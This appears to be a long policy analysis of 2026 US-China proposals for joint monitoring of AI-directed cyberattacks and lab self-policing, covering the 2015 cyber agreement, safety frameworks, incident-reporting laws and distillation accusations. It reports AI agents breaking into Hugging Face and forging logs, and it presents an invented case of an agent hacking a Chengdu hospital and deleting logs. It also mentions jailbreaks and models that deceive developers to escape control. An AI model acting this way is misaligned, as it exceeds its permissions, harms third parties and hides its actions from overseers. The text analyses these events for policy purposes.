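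The burden of joint monitoring would therefore be uneven. The leading American models mostly run on their developers' computers, while several of the best Chinese ones are open-weight. If monitoring relied on labs' usage records, American companies would have much more to contribute, and their customers would have more to lose. American officials could reasonably call that a bad deal. Chinese officials could correctly reply that the agents in both of the summer's incidents ran on American models.

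Monitoring would also become less useful as open-weight models improved. The British institute argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the strongest systems to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. An exchange that relied on labs would work best during that period. Afterwards, the two governments would depend more on whether victims, such as hospitals, banks and telephone companies, were willing to report attacks.

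### A constructed example: a hospital in Chengdu

The following case is invented. A small software company in Malaysia pays for access to an American lab's model and runs an agent on servers in Kuala Lumpur rented from an American cloud provider. It asks the agent to gather medical data for a product test. Nobody has told the agent to break in anywhere, but it finds a password that a hospital employee in Chengdu has left on a public website, logs in, and searches so aggressively that the hospital's admissions system fails. It then deletes some of the logs.

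| Time | What China knows | What the United States knows |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | The hospital knows that its system has failed. Beijing knows nothing. | Nothing. The lab has the agent's requests among millions of others. |
| Day 1 | Investigators find an intruder working too fast for a person, from an American company's servers in Malaysia. | Nothing, unless its spies are already inside the network. |
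| Day 2 | The cloud provider has not answered. Somebody has deleted logs. | Officials read Chinese news reports and deny involvement. They have not yet asked the labs. |
| Day 4 | The provider identifies the Malaysian customer. | The lab matches the times and addresses to an account and reads the instructions. |
| Day 6 | Washington says it was an accident. | Officials are confident that it was one. |

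The danger is greatest on the second day. Chinese investigators know that a hospital was attacked, that American servers were involved and that the attacker tried to hide the evidence, all of which would fit a state operation. The deleted logs are weaker evidence of one than they seem, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face forged logs without any government's help. The American denial is true, but officials who had ordered the attack would also deny it. Chinese leaders might wonder whether the Malaysian company was a front, and the Americans could not rule that out themselves at that point.

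If Beijing sent a message with the times and addresses on the first day, the lab could start its search immediately, which might save two or three days. But China would have to reveal that the attack had succeeded, even though it suspected the recipient at the time. The United States could not have sent a warning first, because the lab had not noticed anything.

Moving quickly would not settle the matter on day 6, either. The best evidence of an accident is the lab's record of what the customer asked for. Washington would need the company's permission, or a legal order, to share it, and Chinese officials would receive a text file supplied by the suspect. They could check parts of it against the hospital's own logs and ask Malaysia to question the customer, which might persuade them. If the agent had run on a downloaded open-weight model, the lab would have no record of the request, and the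 investigation would depend on the Malaysian company's honesty.

### The 2015 agreement

The two governments had tried to cooperate against hacking before. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. According to a White House fact sheet from the time, they also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity in a timely way. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the results, and a hotline would let either side escalate a dispute over such a request.

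The promise did not cover spying for government purposes, such as the theft of millions of US federal personnel records that Washington had discovered that spring. China agreed under pressure. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the visit.

The arrangements worked for a time. Ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016, and approved the hotline at the second meeting. Evidence about the hacking came largely from private security companies. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had targeted seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the agreement was announced. In June 2016, FireEye found that break-ins by the China-based groups it followed had fallen from about 60 a month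 in early 2013 to fewer than ten.

Most of the fall in FireEye's figures came before the agreement, so they do not show that the agreement caused it. The company dated the decline from mid-2014 and pointed to several likely causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the American indictments and the threat of sanctions. It also described the remaining hackers as more selective, which makes them harder to count. The agreement probably confirmed a change already under way and gave China a reason not to reverse it quickly.

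The first Trump administration reaffirmed the commitments at a meeting in October 2017, but the regular talks then stopped as the trade dispute grew. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the allegations. The hotline could not resolve such a disagreement because the two governments did not accept the same facts.

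Joint monitoring would have some advantages over the 2015 agreement, because the two governments would share information about attacks that neither had ordered, and neither would have to give up a kind of spying it valued. But China made its 2015 promise while facing possible sanctions, and nobody has reported a similar penalty for refusing to cooperate in 2026. Private companies supplied much of the evidence on whether China was keeping that promise. For AI-directed attacks, some of the evidence would have to come from the AI labs, which have commercial and legal reasons to say little when their own models were used to direct the attacks.

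### Two governments that hack each other

One objection to joint monitoring is that the United States and China would each be asking their main cyber adversary to help them watch for cyberattacks. The two countries regularly accuse each other of such attacks. In March 2025 China responded to an American indictment of 12 alleged hackers by accusing the United States of attacking Chinese technology companies (Xinhua's *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025)). In July 2026, weeks before the talks, China denied reports that it had infiltrated Paraguay's government networks (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026)). By sharing technical traces of attacks, each country would also show the other which intrusions it had detected and, by omission, which it had missed.

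The Mythos model makes this objection harder to answer. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a June TechCrunch report that the NSA was preparing the model for offensive operations, with several Anthropic engineers working at the agency. If the report is right, Anthropic, which has the best view of attacks made through Claude, was also helping the US government hack. Chinese officials would then have reason to ask who else might see a warning sent to Anthropic.

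Supporters of cooperation reply that criminals and runaway agents threaten both countries, regardless of what their intelligence agencies do. The summer's incidents support this argument, since no government ordered the attack on Hugging Face and the agents could just as easily have searched a Chinese company's servers for their answers. On the criminal threat, Anthropic said in August 2025 that AI had lowered the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks, according to The Star. The commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus proposes that the two governments agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each should do when an autonomous system acts without orders.

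At the start of an attack, nobody knows whether a criminal, an AI agent or a state is responsible. US officials, for example, had privately blamed the Chinese government for the theft of the American personnel records, but in December 2015 Xinhua reported that an investigation had found it to be a criminal case. To apply a rule that covered only criminals and runaway AI agents, governments would first have to know who was responsible, which is what the monitoring was meant to establish. A government could also keep quiet about its own operations by claiming that the rule did not apply.

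A rule based on the victim would be easier to apply. It is immediately clear whether the target is a hospital, for example, so the governments could agree to exchange traces of any AI-directed attack on one before they knew who was behind it. Each could still hide its spying on other targets. Even this rule would require more of them than the incident channel they later agreed on, which does not commit them to investigate anything together.

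## AI labs policing themselves: what the proposal could mean in each country

Unlike joint monitoring, which would depend mostly on governments, self-policing would depend on companies. "Police themselves" could mean three things. A lab can set and follow safety rules for its own models. It can watch its customers for misuse, as Anthropic did when it caught hackers using Claude. It can also warn other labs about the attackers and weaknesses it finds.

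Reuters' sentence, as The Jerusalem Post printed it, best supports the reading that labs would warn each other about attacks, because it mentions sharing information. It also implies that labs would watch for misuse, since a lab cannot warn others about an attack it has not noticed. The sentence gives less support for general safety rules. "Police themselves" would normally include them, but the stated aim was to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, and a lab's rule about biological weapons would not help with that. A rule that keeps test agents off the internet would help a good deal, as the breach of Hugging Face showed.

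A lab can follow its own rules and monitor its own customers without contacting anyone abroad. The best-supported reading of the proposal, which includes warnings, would be the hardest to carry out because only the warnings would require American and Chinese companies to deal with each other.

### American safety frameworks and government reviews

Most leading American labs publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities a model might have, the tests for them, and the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic published the first in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu. These frameworks can change what a company does. Under its own framework, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could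 not rule out that the model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

But each company interprets its own framework and can rewrite it. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its rivals were not stopping.

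The federal government also reviews models, on terms it describes as voluntary. Trump's June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the NSA director to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough for review. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

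The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, and the site concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part in voluntary reviews. But *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models.

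These reviews may not be fully voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the administration used export controls against Anthropic and argues that the system is now "voluntary" in name only. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

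Bessent told Axios in early October that reviews were voluntary but that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," he said, and he thought the labs had come to agree. When asked about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

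In Bessent's version, a lab polices itself until the government disagrees with it. He was talking about American labs, not the September proposal to China, but he was the official who would have presented that proposal, and these remarks are the fullest public account of his thinking on labs' responsibility.

After meeting AI executives at the White House on 29 September, Trump said he saw "tremendous self-policing", nearly the same words Reuters' source used (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026: *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He had just signed a one-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. They also said they would work to stop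 their AI tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The companies already did some of what the accord calls for. The accord came more than three weeks after Reuters' story, so it cannot show what Washington had suggested to Beijing. But it shows that the administration's idea of self-policing could include outside auditors, whom Reuters' source had not mentioned.

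### How American labs warn each other

Some American AI companies already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses unique to frontier AI (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

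The agreement, dated March 2025, lets members share three kinds of information: flaws in models, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards; details of suspected attackers and the technical traces they leave; and dangerous abilities that a model has shown, such as hacking. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

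The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks in the first year, and that this helped them improve their safeguards. This is the Forum's assessment of its own work, and the update does not describe any attack that the exchange prevented. The exchange does show that competitors can share sensitive material if lawyers settle the terms first.

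The exchange leaves out many of the organisations that would need a warning. Hugging Face, for example, is not a member of the Forum, and neither is any Chinese lab. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies, but has not said which ones.

The Forum also distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a particular kind of event. It warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. A California law in effect since January 2026 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report "critical safety incidents". The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A swarm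 of agents could therefore take over a foreign website without clearly triggering the duty to report. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

### Promises and duties in China

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to create safety teams, test models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety work and support research. A revised version in July 2025 put more weight on international cooperation. The government had some influence over the commitments from the start, because the AI Industry Alliance of China, which organised them, has close ties to a research academy under the industry ministry.

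Chinese institutions have also published detailed risk frameworks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published one that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, much as the American frameworks do. A government standards committee issued a broader framework in September 2024 and expanded its coverage of misuse and loss of control a year later.

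The law matters more than any of these documents. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. The assessment mainly covers the content a model generates. The standard companies use to prepare for it lists 31 risks, mostly involving politically forbidden content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights.

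These rules do not apply to a model that a company is still testing internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a Chinese lab running a similar test would not have needed to register the model first. It would have had to report the attack under China's cybersecurity rules, which set much shorter deadlines than the American state laws.

| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
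|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours |
| China, from November 2025 | Serious cybersecurity incidents on a company's network | Provincial internet regulator, for most companies | 4 hours; 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure |
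| China, from September 2021 | Security flaws in a company's own products | Industry ministry | 48 hours |

The Chinese deadlines mean that the authorities may know about a large incident long before any foreign lab hears of it. They do not prove that Chinese companies report more honestly, since a company can still conceal an incident or understate its severity.

### Self-policing under a supervising state

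In the United States, self-policing is an alternative to regulation. Chinese labs don't have that alternative, because the state already decides whether they may offer a chatbot to the public. If Washington asked Beijing to let labs police themselves, Chinese officials could fairly reply that their government already does more than that. They might also see the request as an attempt to get Chinese companies to deal with American ones without the government present.

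American labs would have the opposite worry. Suppose OpenAI warned DeepSeek about a security flaw in one of DeepSeek's products. Under the 2021 rules, DeepSeek would have to tell the industry ministry within 48 hours. American researchers have argued that such reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. OpenAI would therefore have to assume that any warning it sent to a Chinese lab would also reach the Chinese government. This is a more serious version of the problem the Forum describes, because a Chinese lab's duty to report would discourage American labs from sharing at all.

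The US government also has power over its labs. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the company's reported work with the NSA gives Chinese labs their own reason to doubt that a warning would stay private. The main difference between the two systems is that China sets out much of its supervision in published rules, while the Trump administration has relied on export controls and an unpublished framework.

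The difference also makes it harder to compare how safe the labs are. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety practices, OpenAI a C, and Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades. It acknowledged that its scoring rewarded self-regulation and public disclosure, which matter less in China because companies there already face government rules. The low grades are good evidence that the Chinese labs disclosed little, but much weaker evidence of what they did in private.

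### Would it work?

The best argument for self-policing is speed. Once OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files, it could ask Hugging Face about them directly. Sending the question through two governments would have taken longer. Labs also have much of the evidence and technical knowledge that an investigation needs. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

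But labs act quickly only after they notice a problem and decide that it matters. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert in June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Basu cites. Labs are also no longer the only ones with technical knowledge, since British and American government testers could assess Kimi K3's hacking ability. The labs' expertise is a good reason to include them in any arrangement, but not to let them alone decide whether they are complying.

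Self-policing would also avoid the need for a treaty, which two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve. Few policymakers in Washington even want formal talks with China on governing AI. Labs could begin exchanging warnings without a vote, but they could also stop, just as the two governments' 2015 promise on commercial hacking lost its force when relations worsened.

Critics' main objection is that nobody would enforce the rules. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate.

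The labs' record since 2025 gives the critics a good deal of support. xAI published a draft safety framework in time for the Seoul deadline but missed its own date for the final version by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul promise. DeepSeek promised more transparency in December 2024 and released its R1 model the next month, but it did not publish a substantial safety evaluation until September 2025. None of these companies faced a penalty under its promises.

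AI labs do sometimes police themselves. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. Defenders of self-policing can also point out that companies have reasons to behave even without a regulator, because public worry could lead to strict laws. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times.

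The American nuclear power industry offers a partly encouraging precedent for self-policing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it created an institute to inspect its members' plants. The institute earned a good reputation, but it had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut plants down. The power to intervene that Bessent described could provide similar backing for self-policing by American labs, and Beijing has ample power over Chinese labs. Neither government could do much if a lab in the other country broke its promises.

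Commercial rivalry makes promises harder to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their frameworks with competitors in mind, and those competitors were mostly American. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, says that companies in both countries "will be pressing for an advantage". The Forum's members compete just as hard and still share warnings, but they do so under a contract that limits how recipients can use the information, and their own government encourages it.

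Labs would also be judging themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents would have worse consequences as models improved. Outside testing would help, but both countries would have to trust the tester. CAISI found in September 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but Chinese labs would be unlikely to accept CAISI as a neutral auditor because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls against China. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a little more plausible, though it works closely with CAISI.

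### Antitrust

American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. Labs can warn each other about attacks with fairly little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreements on when to release a model, or how quickly to develop the next one, are much riskier because they could restrict what customers can buy.

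This risk became more concrete on 18 September 2026, two days before the New York talks, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. The complaint is about a slowdown, so it would not directly threaten an exchange of warnings about hackers. But if subscribers can sue over public statements, company lawyers will be wary of private meetings with rivals, especially if the agenda includes limits on new models.

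Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In June Meserole had asked Congress for clear guidance. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information about threats. American and Chinese labs would need firmer protection to agree on limits to their models, and a waiver written for talks among American companies might not cover Chinese ones.

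### Export controls, secrets and data law

Meserole also wanted guidance on export controls, which are a bigger obstacle to dealing with Chinese labs. Under American law, explaining controlled technology to a foreign business can count as exporting it. Existing controls on hacking software make exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, so a narrow warning may well be legal. A detailed account of how Mythos broke into a program is less clearly legal, especially after the administration applied export controls to the model itself. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the unpublished White House framework prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

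Labs would also want to protect their trade secrets. The Forum's members can share jailbreaks partly because their agreement limits what recipients may do with them. An American company could put the same terms in a contract with a Chinese lab, but it would struggle to find out whether the lab had used a warning to improve its own products. If the lab had, the company would also struggle to enforce an American judgment in China.

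Chinese law restricts what Chinese labs can share with American ones. The 2021 rules forbid companies to give undisclosed security flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product. DeepSeek could tell OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT, but not about one in a third company's software that both labs used, until that flaw became public. Companies also need government approval to send abroad any data that the authorities classify as "important", a term that leaves officials plenty of discretion. Beijing has had a recent reason to be strict. According to Brown, Bessent said in his Axios interview that Kimi, Moonshot's model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that the incident had helped convince the Chinese of the technology's power.

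Even if lawyers solved these problems, the labs would still distrust each other. American companies accuse several of the leading Chinese labs of distilling their models, which Beijing denies. Meserole considers unauthorised distillation itself a security threat, because it copies a model's abilities without the safeguards. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum since April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation. If so, the organisation with the most experience of running such an exchange has also been helping its members guard against distillation by Chinese labs.

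Labs could avoid direct contact by sending their warnings through governments. The US government may already have a suitable office in the clearinghouse that Trump's June order told the Treasury to form, where AI companies and infrastructure operators voluntarily coordinate finding and patching software flaws. But the order also told the Treasury to consult the NSA when setting it up. A Chinese lab that received a warning from the clearinghouse would wonder what the NSA had left out, and an American lab would have the same doubts about warnings sent through a Chinese ministry.

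## Reactions in Washington and Beijing before the talks, 5 to 19 September

On Monday 7 September, the Chinese foreign ministry held its first briefing since the Reuters story. A reporter from the French news agency AFP asked whether the ministry could confirm the talks and what China expected from them. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that "China and the U.S. maintain communication on AI," according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026). Xinhua reported her reply in a single Chinese sentence that afternoon.

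Beijing therefore gave no public answer on joint monitoring or self-policing. AFP's question had not mentioned either idea, so Mao's short reply is not evidence that China disliked them. She avoided the substance, as the White House had when it denied only the date.

When a Chinese newspaper asked her about AI the next day, Mao said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and had founded an international organisation to help them get access to the technology (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 8, 2026*, 2026).

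A Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account had been more specific in early September, setting out conditions for the talks. Imran Khalid, whose Foreign Policy In Focus commentary called for shared rules, describes these conditions as procedural, beginning with joint definitions. The account published them before Reuters described the American proposals, so they were not a reply to those proposals. Beijing could disown a commentary account more easily than it could a spokeswoman.

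### Six companies accused of distillation

Relations between the two technology delegations seemed good at the start of the month. On 1 September Kratsios told reporters that his meeting with Yin Hejun in North Carolina had been "great", The Jerusalem Post reported. A week later, three American agencies accused six of China's best-known AI companies of copying American models.

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the accusation on 8 September in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They wrote that since at least late 2024 the companies had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They considered distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

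| Company | Period | American models it allegedly distilled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, including Claude Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Versions of Claude, and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Versions of Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Versions of Claude and GPT |
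| Z.AI, also known as Zhipu | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

American labs restrict the use of their models in China. The agencies said the companies got around this by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers that hid the user's identity, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They said the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and used software that switched to another route if an American lab blocked one. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

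These charges are unusually detailed, but the NSA, CISA and FBI did not set out the account records behind each one. Some of the details also conflict. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of those 12 models existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek updated during 2025. The mismatch weakens their account of DeepSeek more than it weakens the general charge, which also covers five other companies.

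The agencies' most serious claim for diplomacy was that all this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". In April Kratsios's office had stopped short of accusing Beijing of endorsing distillation. The agencies' claim did not go that far either, since officials can know about a practice without ordering or helping it. The agencies gave no explanation alongside this judgment, perhaps because it rested on secret intelligence. If they were right, American negotiators had reason to doubt that Beijing would hold its labs to any promise about security.

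The agencies also recommended that American labs, cloud companies and resellers share intelligence with one another to uncover distillation. They advised labs that suspected distillation to alter their answers subtly, to make the copied data less useful. Under the self-policing proposal, those labs might also have to exchange security warnings with the companies they were helping to investigate. Because of the advice to alter answers, a Chinese lab might reasonably question whether the American warnings were accurate.

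### Two Chinese ministries reply

Mao answered the accusation on 9 September. She said that China's progress in AI came from "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and from open cooperation, and she asked the United States to stop making false allegations. She added that the two countries, as major AI powers, should cooperate more (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026).

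China's commerce ministry used the word "groundless". It also said that many AI companies used distillation and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to an Associated Press report published as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The two ministries' answers were in tension, because the foreign ministry credited Chinese companies' own work while the commerce ministry defended distillation as normal. The American agencies had already accepted that distillation was a legitimate technique, but complained that the Chinese companies had evaded restrictions and broken American labs' terms of use to do it.

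In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) noted that the foreign ministry had not addressed any of the charges against particular companies or disputed the account of how they had routed their requests. She knew of no such rebuttal from the companies either. The criticism is fair, but a foreign ministry would be unlikely to know how MiniMax bought its subscriptions, and the Americans had not published the records that a detailed rebuttal would need to address.

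State media emphasized different parts of the reply for English and Chinese readers. China Daily's English report was headlined *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The headline of Xinhua's Chinese report, *外交部：中美都是人工智能大国 应加强合作* (Wan and Feng, 2026), means "Foreign ministry: China and the US are both major AI powers and should strengthen cooperation". Xinhua mentioned the accusation only as reports that the American side had accused Chinese companies of "copying", and did not name the agencies or any of the six companies. Chinese officials had told the Americans that they saw the AI talks as a major result of the summit, and a headline about cooperation was consistent with wanting to protect the talks.

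At the same briefing, AFP asked about a case much closer to what Washington had proposed. Calif, an American security company, had announced that it had built an AI-assisted hacking tool that could get into personal accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Calif had warned WeChat's owner, Tencent, which said it had fixed the problem. Mao replied that she was not familiar with the specifics and that China opposed the malicious use of AI. Calif and Tencent had dealt with the flaw without any agreement between their governments, but a warning to a company about a flaw in its own product is the easiest kind to send and to accept.

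### The earlier charge against Moonshot

The agencies' claim that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 repeated an accusation Kratsios had made during the summer. Reuters dated his accusation to June, but Khalid dates it to 22 July, when Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had run a covert industrial campaign. The July date is much more plausible because Moonshot did not release K3 until 16 July.

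Khalid thinks the charge is weak because of the timing. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, only 15 days before Moonshot released K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said there was "not even frankly time" to do what Kratsios described. AI researcher Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argued that distillation matters less each year, since every lab would already be at the frontier if copying outputs were enough. Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own architecture.

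Fifteen days is too short to build such a model from another's answers. But Anthropic was restoring access to Fable 5, so customers had presumably been able to use it earlier, and Moonshot could have collected answers then. A lab can also add distilled data during fine-tuning, when the model is already largely built, and the agencies listed fine-tuning among Moonshot's uses of American models. The timing is therefore a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the claim that it used Fable to improve K3.

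### Amodei asks for a slowdown, and Trump refuses

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive started a different argument about China with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had long argued that a company could build powerful AI carefully and get labs to compete on safety, but over the previous few months he had decided that this was not enough, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. According to ABC News, he predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow down.

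Amodei wrote that a worldwide AI slowdown would "require cooperation with China", and that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

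These requests are consistent if a longer American lead would give American labs time to slow down without falling behind. They are harder to reconcile from Beijing's perspective, because China would have to cooperate with a plan designed partly to keep it behind. They also illustrate Triolo's objection that the leading American labs take a harder line on China than the rest of their industry. Any exchange of warnings between labs would need Anthropic, whose chief executive was publicly asking for tighter restrictions on the Chinese companies that would take part.

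Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down, Axios later reported. Trump rejected it. On 13 September he played down calls for his administration to intervene and said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

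Trump's remarks ruled out, for the moment, any agreement with China that would slow American labs. Both September proposals were still possible, since a lab could share warnings about hackers and still develop its next model at full speed, and someone can worry about attacks on banks without believing that AI threatens humanity. The proposals also fit the light regulation that Washington had urged on the G20 at the start of the month. But Trump's comments made it harder for Bessent to persuade the Chinese that the US government took the dangers seriously, especially as they already doubted how well Washington regulated its most advanced models.

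American commentators criticised Amodei from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also pointed out that Amodei feared AI might escape human control altogether, in which case having been ahead would be little comfort to the United States.

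### Doubts about dealing with Beijing

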